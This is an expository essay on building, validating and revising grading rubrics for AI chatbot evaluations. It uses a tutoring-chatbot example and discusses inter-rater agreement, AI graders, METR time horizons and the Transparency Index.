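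The school authority needs a yes or no, which requires a pass mark. A mark of 70% means little without knowing what the alternative would score. The International Network suggests using human baselines for this, and the evaluator could apply the same rubric to transcripts of human tutors. The chatbot's 75% looks good if the tutors reach level 2 in 60% of conversations, but not if they reach it in 95%.

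A chatbot can also pass on its average score despite rare but serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench dropped by a third, and that models were unreliable in emergencies despite good averages. The school authority might therefore also require that no more than 5% of conversations score at level 0. The first chatbot, with 20 out of 200, would fail, and the rival, with 2, would pass.

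Deciding how much failure to tolerate is the clearest value judgement in the process, so it belongs to the school authority, which answers to parents, rather than to the evaluator. The authority also has to commit to the weights, the pass mark and the cap before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, someone who knows the chatbot scored 75% could pass or fail it by setting the pass mark at 70% or 80%.

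### Piloting, and why criteria shift

Before grading the 200 conversations, two teachers try the rubric on practice ones. In one, the pupil writes, "I got 2/5, is that right?" and the chatbot answers, "No, it's 5/6." One teacher chooses level 0. The other points out that level 0 covers solutions given before the pupil has tried a step, and this pupil had tried. Levels 1 and 2 don't fit either, because the chatbot gave the solution away, so the rubric has no level for this reply. The evaluator rewrites level 0 as "gives the solution before the pupil has had a chance to correct the mistake".

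A scorer's understanding of a criterion can also change while its wording stays the same, and this kind of change is harder to notice. In several practice conversations, the chatbot works through a similar problem, 1/4 + 2/3, and then asks the pupil to do the original one. The first time a teacher sees this, she thinks it is good teaching and chooses level 2. By the fifth time, she has noticed that the pupil could finish by copying the pattern, and she chooses level 1.

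Shreya Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) for the way people's criteria change as they grade. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. Whoever writes a criterion has not yet seen most of the replies it will be applied to, so each unexpected reply forces a decision the writer never made. Careful drafting can reduce these surprises but can't eliminate them, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write.

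If a grader's reading of the rubric drifts, early and late grades can't be compared. If the teacher began the real test with the lenient reading and finished with the strict one, the order of the transcripts would affect the score. After the pilot, the evaluator therefore settles the disputed cases in writing, freezes the rubric, and has every conversation graded with that version. The International Network allows evaluators to refine a rubric on early outputs if they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The practice conversations should come from several chatbots, or the rubric will be tailored to the one under test.

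Seven of Transluce's 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven, which are more exploratory, during its work. They include a model's willingness to write fiction that appears to be about the user's own suicide. A team that refused to change its criteria would have missed this, one of the more important findings. But results on criteria that a team chose after seeing outputs deserve more caution, because a striking pattern in one set of conversations is likely to look weaker in the next. Transluce labels the two groups and has released the transcripts and rubrics, so others can grade the same conversations by different criteria.

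The last step is training the graders. The teachers grade a shared batch, compare their reasons, and then work separately. A second team with the same criteria but different instructions could grade differently, so the instructions are in practice part of the rubric. *Nature Medicine* published *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) with the full sheet given to the clinician graders.

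### How far graders agree

The two teachers now grade all 200 conversations. Each gives 20 of them level 0, the most serious verdict, and they agree on whether level 0 applies in 180 conversations.

| | Second teacher flags | Second teacher does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First teacher does not | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 90% (180 of 200 conversations), but most of that comes from the 170 conversations that neither teacher had any reason to flag. The second teacher flagged only half of the 20 conversations that the first teacher flagged.

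Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If each teacher flagged a random tenth of the conversations, both would flag the same one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and both would pass the same one 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the graders actually covered:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

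A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In conversations, chance alone would give 164 matches out of 200. The teachers had 180 matches, which is 16 of the 36 possible above chance, so kappa is about 0.44.

Experts agreed with ImpactBench's AI grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, less than the teachers' 90%. Yet kappa was 0.667, which together with the 83.3% implies chance agreement of only about 50%. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so comparing it between two tests can mislead. If each teacher had flagged 100 conversations and their verdicts had still matched on 180, their kappa would have been 0.80. An evaluator should publish the full table along with kappa.

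HealthBench's physicians do not look much more consistent than the two teachers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met one of the 34 consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", chance agreement would be about 65%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36. This rough calculation pools very different criteria, but it suggests that chance could account for much of the 77.5% agreement.

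Low agreement among experts also occurs outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

### Errors and differences in values

A low kappa shows that graders disagree but not why. Suppose the two teachers go back over their 20 mismatches. In six, one teacher missed a solution in the chatbot's fourth reply. In six others, one mistook a quotation of the pupil's wrong answer for the solution. These twelve are errors, and the teacher who made each one corrects it as soon as the other points it out.

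In the remaining eight, the pupil writes something like "I give up, I hate maths" and the chatbot gives the answer. One teacher thinks the pupil has had a chance to try and that kindness now matters more. The other thinks this is exactly when a good tutor should withhold the answer. Both have read the transcript correctly, and neither changes her mind after hearing the other's reasons.

Disagreement between graders is error if one of them withdraws the verdict after being shown something in the transcript or the rubric. It may be a difference in values if they still disagree while accepting the same facts and the same reading of the criterion. In an intermediate case, the transcript lacks a fact that both graders would consider decisive, such as whether a pupil had already spent an hour on the problem, and more information would resolve the disagreement.

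If the twelve errors split evenly between the teachers, each still flags 20 conversations after the corrections, but they now agree on 192 and kappa rises to 0.78. Both flag 16 conversations and at least one flags 24, so the share at level 0 is 8% or 12%, depending on whose values apply. Under a cap of 5%, the chatbot fails either way. Under a cap of 10%, it passes at 8% and fails at 12%, so the evaluator should report both figures and let the school authority choose. Forcing the teachers to agree would raise kappa but hide that choice from the authority.

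Professional training does not remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions and a calibrated rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their agreement was consistently poor. The study attributes this to their different frameworks for practice, shaped by professional, personal and cultural experience. If that is right, the average of their ratings reflects a standard that none of them holds.

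The HealthBench data fit this explanation only in part. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders aren't the main cause. But each physician judged a case only once, so the data can't separate considered differences over particular cases from slips. Having some physicians grade the same cases again a month later would help, since they should repeat their considered judgments but few of their slips.

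Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that evaluators can act on. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Filling gaps in the test conversations should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Some items are also ambiguous on purpose, for example to test whether a chatbot asks for more details, and removing the ambiguity would defeat their purpose.

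### AI models as graders

Transluce's evaluation produced more than a million grading results. Grading by hand at two minutes each would have taken over 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. This workload is the main reason evaluators use AI graders. AI graders also don't get tired or upset, which matters when the transcripts are about suicide.

AI graders have their own biases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn of self-preference, where a model favours its own outputs, and recommend a grader from a different model family than the system under test. They also warn of position bias, where the order of two answers affects which one the grader prefers. Evaluators can check for this by presenting each pair in both orders and discarding any verdict that changes. Some teams use a "jury" of several models,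 which helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues' *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* applies this approach to chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis.

The basic safeguard for an AI grader is to have people grade a representative sample of the same answers and compare the scores. Correlation alone doesn't show that the scores agree, because an AI grader that marked every answer exactly one point higher than the human graders would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore used correlation only as a first filter for the 54 AI graders it tested, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

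Evaluators can also use the sample to correct the score. Suppose an AI grader puts 150 of the tutor's 200 conversations, or 75%, at level 2. On the sample, it recognizes 95% of the conversations that teachers put at level 2, but it also wrongly passes 30% of the others. If *t* is the true share, the grader will report 0.95*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*). Setting that equal to 0.75 gives a *t* of about 0.69, so a tutor that seemed to clear a pass mark of 70% has narrowly missed it. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. A random sample of 40 conversations would include only about a dozen below level 2, too few to estimate the 30% rate precisely.

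It also matters whose grades serve as the standard. In the Samiksha pilot, the AI grader and the Indian raters ranked different models first. An AI grader that matched American physicians perfectly might still have disagreed with those raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Evaluators often treat the level of agreement between people as the standard an AI grader has to meet. That standard is reasonable when people agree closely, but when the kappa between physicians is near 0.36, a grader can meet it and still give a verdict that many physicians would reject.

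These checks apply to only one version of the grader. Suppose the grader's developer replaces it with a new version, which puts 138 of the tutor's stored conversations at level 2, where the old version put 150. The tutor's maker then releases an update, and the new grader puts 144 of the updated tutor's conversations at level 2. Anyone who compares 144 with 150 will conclude that the tutor got worse, but under the new grader it improved from 138 to 144.

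Farrow and colleagues' experiment suggests that this danger is greatest for generic rubrics, where changing the grader changed the results most. The International Network's rule is to use the same criteria and graders for every system in a comparison. An evaluator can follow this rule by storing a copy of an openly released model to use as the grader, or by regrading old transcripts whenever a hosted grader changes. The evaluator also needs to compare the new version with the human sample, because a more capable model may still agree less with the teachers.

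### What automatic grading leaves out

A common objection to automatic grading is that it favours whatever is easy to score, and the rule that a tutor must never state the answer was a crude example of this. AI graders weaken the objection because they can apply criteria that call for judgement. For example, Transluce's graders looked for models that help with a practical task while missing signs of the user's distress, a pattern no keyword search could detect.

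AI-written rubrics may also favor easy targets. Of the criteria that one AI system generated for the paired medical answers, 79% concerned specific facts. By contrast, when Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench's consensus criteria, the models classified about 70% as normative, meaning that they call for a judgement about what a good reply should do. The contrast is only suggestive, because the paired answers came from a dataset about factual errors and the three models agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.43.

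There is stronger evidence that graders miss errors the rubric's writers did not foresee. Farrow and colleagues took medical answers written by OpenAI's model o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, choosing from 13 types such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. AI graders then scored both versions on HealthBench and two other medical tests. The score often did not change. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about the same as the safe original.

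It is less certain how many of the inserted errors would have harmed a patient. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in 80% of reviews, but the two reviewers of a pair agreed only 69% of the time, barely more than the 68% expected by chance. The blind spot itself doesn't depend on their judgments, because a hundredfold overdose is obviously dangerous.

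Adding criteria for known types of error helped, as did checking answers against retrieved medical sources. But both methods also flagged some of the original answers, and criteria can cover only errors that someone has thought of. Missed errors affect more than the score, because developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less accurate.

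Other omissions come from automating the user as well as the grader. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk as children do, and that short conversations miss effects that can develop over weeks of use, such as a child's growing attachment to a chatbot. A human grader reading the same transcripts would miss those effects too.

The objection is a sound warning about design, but it doesn't justify giving up AI graders, since few evaluators could grade thousands of conversations without them. The better remedy is to also have people read some transcripts without a rubric. The tutor's evaluator could give ten teachers 20 transcripts each and ask them to write down anything that bothers them. If several report that the chatbot praises wrong answers, a fault that no criterion covers, the evaluator can publish that finding next to the score and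 draft a criterion for the next version of the test.

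## Revising a rubric when models and uses change

Suppose the teachers who read the tutoring chatbot's transcripts without a rubric find that it praises wrong answers, and the evaluator adds a criterion against this. Later scores will then mean something slightly different from earlier ones. But if the evaluator leaves the rubric alone, the chatbot will keep getting full marks despite this fault. Sometimes the system or its users have changed and the rubric is still fine, so the evaluator first has to know which version of the system and which users the existing finding covers.

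### What a finding covers

A finding holds only within its evaluation boundary. Kalkar and colleagues say that, besides the version, users and permitted uses, the evaluator should record the system's components and connected tools, its input data, its safeguards, the excluded uses, the other people affected, who makes the final decision, and anything the evaluator left out. The finding then applies only to that defined service, not to the developer, the model family or the brand.

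A new model version can fail where the old one succeeded, even if it is better overall. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release one about every two months. New users write differently. Schwartz and Waters call the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and act on them "user entropy". Scripted messages from eleven-year-olds, for example, contain little of what an adult returning to education would type. A new workflow changes what the answers are for. If teachers start using the tutor to mark homework, its score for withholding solutions is no longer relevant to that use. Schools in another country may teach in another language, use a different method for long division and follow different rules on children's data.

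Retesting for every new combination would be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues write that a finding should not transfer "automatically", which leaves room for a transfer backed by evidence, but they do not say how much evidence is enough. Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, specifies how much evidence a variant of a tested model needs to share its rating. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a variant within 10% of the tested car's weight needs no further data. Between 10% and 20%, the manufacturer's own test data is enough, and above 20% Euro NCAP requires official crash tests. The variant shares the rating if its test scores are within 10% of the tested car's and its overall rating is no worse.

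The same approach would be harder to apply to AI. Weight is a reasonable guide to how a car will behave in a crash, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much two versions of a chatbot differ, and an update that looks minor may change a lot. The evaluator should therefore run at least a sample of the conversations after each update. A sample of 40 would catch only large changes, since a score of 80% on 40 conversations has a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either way.

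### When the rubric itself needs to change

An update usually calls for another test with the same rubric. The rubric needs revising when it can no longer describe what happens or tell good systems from bad ones. Several events should start a review:

- The system gains a tool that the test never exercises. If the tutor begins to accept photographs, a pupil can submit a whole worksheet at once, and 200 typed conversations won't show how it responds.
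- A new group of people starts using it, and the wording of the criteria doesn't fit them.
- An incident or complaint describes a failure that would have scored well.
- Most systems score near the maximum.
- Graders or developers keep misreading a criterion.
- Someone identifies a harm that the rubric missed.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI companies, listed ambiguous criteria, saturation and outside developments as reasons for future changes. Euro NCAP's latest revision is an example of a change prompted by outside developments. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that the 2026 crash criteria more fully cover occupants of different ages, sexes and statures, especially the elderly.

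Kalkar and colleagues point out that a rubric can also go out of date while the system stays the same. For example, pupils might discover that typing "I give up" twice makes the tutor give them the answer. The scripted pupils would then no longer resemble the real ones.

The problems caused by scores near the maximum are easy to overlook because the scores still look like measurements. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. If a task takes people *t* hours, METR models the AI's chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

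METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR reported that models had nearly saturated the larger set as well. In May it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

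METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a strictly better performance got a lower score. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it had also failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes and fitted the curve again, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length. The curve's shape mattered more than it should have because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail them.

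### A procedure for revision

For the tutor, a revision could go through seven steps.

1. *Proposal.* A teacher proposes that a conversation should not reach level 2 if the chatbot praises a wrong answer.
2. *Evidence.* The evaluator collects the transcripts that prompted the proposal, along with any complaints, and estimates how common the fault is.
3. *Consultation.* The evaluator returns to the teachers, parents and school authority whose concerns shaped the first version. A new set of advisers might change the purpose of the test without noticing.
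4. *Trial.* Graders apply the draft to practice conversations. They may find, for instance, that they can't agree on whether "Good try!" counts as praise.
5. *Numbered version.* The number should tell readers whether scores remain comparable, with 1.1 for a clarification and 2 for a change that breaks the series.
6. *Change log.* A dated entry records what changed, who asked for it, why, and how it affected scores.
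7. *Expiry date.* After this date the evaluator must renew the rubric or withdraw it.

METR's results page has a dated list of updates and displays the results of versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately. The list includes a correction from March 2026, when METR fixed a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The fix lowered some of them by up to 20%. Corrections and revisions need different treatment. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, a retest replaces an invalid result, while a reassessment under newer requirements appears alongside the original rating. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule, since a score that was correct under the old criteria remains correct for those criteria.

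Euro NCAP also sets expiry dates. It freezes its protocols for three years at a time, and a rating lasts for the rest of the current period plus two more, so between six and nine years. Every year the manufacturer must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes still meet the criteria. Without that confirmation, Euro NCAP suspends the rating or may discontinue it. A three-year freeze would be too long for AI, because a developer releasing a model every two months would release 18 in that time. Kalkar and colleagues leave the right interval to further research. Until then, it would be sensible to let the tutor's finding lapse at the next model change or after a year, whichever comes first, and to review the rubric every year.

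Anyone should be able to propose a revision, including the developer, which knows first about new features, but fewer parties should be able to veto one. The school authority should be able to block a change in what counts as passing, because it chose the pass mark. The people whom a criterion protects should be able to block its removal. The developer should have no veto, because it could then block any criterion that its product fails. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, in a licensing system, the oversight body also review changes to the decision criteria after an evaluation has begun.

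Developers can influence a rubric even without a veto over it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes based partly on conversations with the companies it scores. Some questions now concern only a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who holds it. Both changes are defensible, since companies had disclosed nothing on several topics. But they also make points easier to earn, so a change log should record who asked for each change.

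### Separating the rubric's effect from the model's

Suppose the tutor scores 80% under version 1 of the rubric. The company then updates the tutor, the evaluator adds the criterion about praise, and the updated tutor scores 72% under version 2. A newspaper would report that the tutor got worse, even though the new criterion may explain the drop.

The evaluator still has the old tutor's 200 transcripts and grades them again under version 2, with the same grader. Of the 160 conversations that reached level 2 before, 24 contain praise for a wrong answer, which leaves 136, or 68%. The fall of 8 points now splits in two:

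72 − 80 = (68 − 80) + (72 − 68) = −12 + 4

The new rubric lowered the score by 12 points and the new model raised it by 4, so the updated tutor did better than the old one under the stricter rubric.

The 12-point drop from the new rubric is more certain than the 4-point gain from the new model. The drop comes from grading the same transcripts twice, so chance variation in the chatbot's replies does not affect it, and the evaluator can say that the new rubric lowered the score. The gain comes from comparing two sets of replies, which can differ by chance. If the tutors' verdicts differ on 24 conversations, with 16 favouring the new model and 8 the old, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +9 points, so the evaluator cannot yet say that the new model is better.

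The split also depends on the order of the two steps. Suppose the evaluator grades the updated tutor under version 1 as well and gets 78%.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tutor | 80% | 68% |
| Updated tutor | 78% | 72% |

The update lowered the tutor's score by 2 points under version 1 of the rubric and raised it by 4 points under version 2. The updated tutor gives useful help slightly less often but praises far fewer wrong answers. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much misplaced praise matters, so the evaluator should publish all four scores.

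METR faced the same problem when it released version 1.1, because it changed its tasks and its testing software together. It ran some models in more than one combination. For OpenAI's o3, the estimated horizons in minutes were:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

If the software changes first, it lowers the horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it by 41. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 22 minutes, and the software then raises it by 3. Each estimate is uncertain by very roughly a factor of two, so part of the discrepancy is noise. METR concluded from its comparisons that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes across models.

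A revision sometimes changes trends less than individual scores, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

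Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. Under version 1.1, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates dropped for older models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It judged that the better suite was worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

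### Anchor items

When only the scoring changes, evaluators can rescore stored transcripts. When the items change, they have to run the old systems again, which may be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. For the earliest models, METR joined the old estimates to the new series. The combined trend has the same doubling time as before, about 196 days, but its early part is still based on the old tasks.

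Anchor items, which appear unchanged in both versions so that every system answers them, are a partial substitute. Suppose the tutor's evaluator replaces 150 of the 200 conversations with harder ones and keeps the other 50 as anchors, while the rubric stays the same.

| | Anchors (50) | Other items (150) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tutor, old test | 40 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| New tutor, new test | 42 (84%) | 102 (68%) | 144 (72%) |

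The total fell by 8 points, but the new tutor did better on the anchors. To estimate how the old tutor would have done on the new items, the evaluator can compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the anchors, the old tutor's odds are 80/20, or 4, and the new tutor's are 84/16, or 5.25, which is about 1.31 times as high. The new tutor's odds on the new items are 68/32, or about 2.1. Dividing by 1.31 gives odds of about 1.6 for the old tutor, or a 62% success rate. By this estimate, the old tutor would have scored about 66% on the whole new test, about 6 points below the new tutor.

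This calculation has two weaknesses. The first is that the estimate depends on a difference of two conversations among the 50 anchors, which could easily be due to chance. Fifty anchors are too few to detect a modest improvement.

The calculation also assumes that the new tutor's advantage on the anchors carries over to the rest of the test. METR's data show why it might not. Excluding METR's public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, and a few tasks from one set on AI research account for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at the kind of optimization problem they contain. If an evaluator had used those tasks as anchors, the method would have overstated the model's general progress. Contaminated anchors would have the same effect. Anchors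 should therefore cover the same range of topics and difficulty as the full test.

### When the construct has changed

Anchors cannot link two tests that measure different things. A criterion against praising wrong answers improves the measurement of the original construct, support for the pupil's own reasoning, because such praise leaves the pupil's mistake in place. If the parents then persuade the evaluator to add conversations in which a child mentions being bullied, those conversations measure something else. A tutor can get better at teaching fractions and worse at responding to a distressed child, and anchors about fractions would show only the improvement. The evaluator should score the new conversations separately and start a new series for those scores.

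The change can be harder to spot when the unit of measurement stays the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate each item's difficulty from who succeeds on it. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When an evaluator adds longer tasks, a doubling of the time horizon may therefore no longer represent the same amount of progress. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show where human time and AI difficulty diverge.

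METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went beyond longer tasks. It added open-ended work that depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Meanwhile, models continued to improve rapidly at coding. A single score that averaged both kinds of task would depend mainly on how many of each METR had included.

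### The Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 41

The Transparency Index is an example of a rubric in which a revision changed nearly everything at once. University researchers score developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, against 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator, such as the size of its training data, on which it discloses enough information. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

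The rise followed a change in method, with the indicators left as they were. In 2024, companies submitted their own reports, whereas researchers had previously searched for public information. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public did learn more, but a company's score could rise just because it had been asked for the information.

For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Several became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing a model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed, and the 13 now include two Chinese developers. Six of the 13 submitted no report, so the researchers compiled one for each. Those reports scored about half as much on average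 as the ones that companies wrote.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all this could have contributed to the fall. They first compare only the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025. Seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. This removes the effect of new companies but not of new indicators. They then compare individual disclosures, some of which show losses of transparency that no change in scoring can explain. AI21 Labs used to state that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and no longer gives a figure. OpenAI used to name its computing provider and no longer does.

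It is not known how much of the 17-point drop comes from the companies and how much from the rubric. Wan and colleagues give examples of lost disclosures but no total for the nine unchanged indicators, and nine are too few for a good comparison, since each would be worth 11 points out of 100. Rescoring the 2024 reports with the new rubric wouldn't work as it did for the tutor, because companies may have left out information only because nobody had asked for it. Keeping about 30 of the old indicators for one more year and publishing a separate score for them would have allowed a better comparison. Without that score, the evidence doesn't establish that average transparency fell by 17 points, though there is good evidence that several large developers became more secretive.

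The revision may also have made the indicators clearer. Two researchers score each company on each indicator independently, and their agreement rose from 85.3% in 2024 to 89.4% in 2025. Some of the increase could come from the different mix of companies.

### Changing criteria after seeing the results

Revising a rubric after seeing the scores carries the same danger as moving the pass mark, even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the pass mark for the updated tutor is 75%. After it scores 72%, the company objects that "Good try!" is ordinary encouragement and shouldn't count as praise for a wrong answer. The objection is reasonable, and accepting it moves eight conversations up to level 2, so the tutor passes with 76%. But if the tutor had scored 78%, the company would have had no reason to object, and nobody would have looked for mistakes that had raised the score.

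Reasonable choices of analysis method can make a large difference to a result. METR fitted Opus 4.6's results with eleven alternative methods, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR published the full set, but an analyst with a stake in the answer could have published only one estimate and defended it honestly.

Outdated criteria also bias results. Developers improve what a rubric checks while faults outside it remain, so an old safety rubric tends to make systems look safer than they are. An old capability test tends to understate what a model can do, because it cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. Both errors grow over time and cannot be detected from the score.

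An evaluator can avoid most of the conflict by revising the rubric only between rounds of testing. The tutor's result stays at 72%, a fail, and the question about "Good try!" goes into the next version. This is harsh on the company if its objection is right, so the report should give both figures and explain the dispute.

Severe harms need an exception. If a transcript shows the tutor telling a distressed child how to hurt herself, the evaluator should report it immediately, even if no criterion covers it. One transcript is enough to prove that something can happen, however the evaluator found it. Advance planning matters for claims about how often something happens or which system is better, because choosing criteria selectively can create the result in those cases.

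### Plans recorded in advance

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record a written plan before testing begins. The plan names the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator may depart from the plan but must document and justify each change. The final report must separate the results of planned tests from findings from further exploration.

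An evaluation plan constrains the evaluator most by specifying the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Under a plan that passes the tutor if at least 75% of 200 conversations reach level 2 and no more than 5% fall to level 0, the evaluator has little to decide afterwards, whereas a plan to "assess the quality of tutoring" rules out nothing. Someone other than the evaluator, such as the school authority, should hold a dated copy of the plan. CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, which shows that committing in advance is practical, but Kalkar and colleagues offer no evidence on how much such plans improve AI evaluations.

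The proposal would also give evaluators a financial reason not to pursue unexpected findings. The plan would double as the evaluator's bid for the work, and payment would depend partly on having followed it. Documented changes would be allowed, but they would mean more paperwork and perhaps a budget review. Setting aside some paid hours for exploration in every plan would reduce that pressure.

Reporting planned and exploratory results separately lets the evaluator publish unexpected findings without presenting them as tests whose pass and fail criteria were set in advance. For the tutor, the score and the verdict are the planned results. The finding that it praises wrong answers is exploratory, and so is any estimate of how often it does so, because the evaluator went looking after noticing a few examples. Labels alone are weak protection, since the exploratory finding is often more striking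 and may be all that a newspaper prints.

Confirming the finding on unread transcripts provides stronger evidence. The evaluator could read 100 of the 200 transcripts, write the new criterion, and then apply it to the other 100. Scoring only 100 transcripts widens the 95% interval around a score of 80% from about 5.5 points either way to about 8.

Evaluators can also plan revisions in advance. The Transparency Index's editions said in advance that indicators might change, and the 2024 edition explained why, but neither committed the researchers to particular changes or to a way of linking the scores. Euro NCAP fixes its revision timetable, so no single manufacturer's result decides when the criteria change. Euro NCAP (2025) called its 2026 revision the largest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first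 two cars tested under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the standard became harder to meet. Five stars from 2026 do not mean the same as five stars from 2025, so the date on a rating matters. An AI evaluator could also use a fixed timetable, with a shorter interval of perhaps six months, and allow unscheduled revisions only for severe harms.

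## What to publish and what to withhold

A version number shows readers that a rubric has changed, but they need the rubric itself to judge the change. Outsiders can check only the parts of an evaluation that they can see, which is a strong argument for publishing everything. But if the tutor's evaluator posts all 200 conversations online, the next version of the chatbot may learn from them, and its score will then partly measure how well it remembers them.

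### The contents of a complete release

For the tutor, a complete release would have ten parts.

| Part | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Items | Whether the pupils' messages are realistic and cover the subject |
| Rubric | Whether the levels fit the construct, and what they leave out |
| Grader instructions | Whether another grader would read the rubric the same way |
| Prompts | Whether the instructions given to the chatbot helped or hindered it |
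| Code | Whether the software cut off replies or miscounted grades |
| Settings | Whether the version and configuration match what pupils use |
| Raw outputs | Whether the grades are right, and what the rubric missed |
| Scores for each item | Whether the total and its interval are right, and where failures cluster |
| Funding | Who had a stake in the result |
| Terms of access | What the developer could forbid, delay or see in advance |

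An outsider can recompute the 75% result from the item scores alone. Regrading the answers also requires the raw outputs, the rubric and the grader instructions, and rerunning the test requires nearly all of the evaluation materials.

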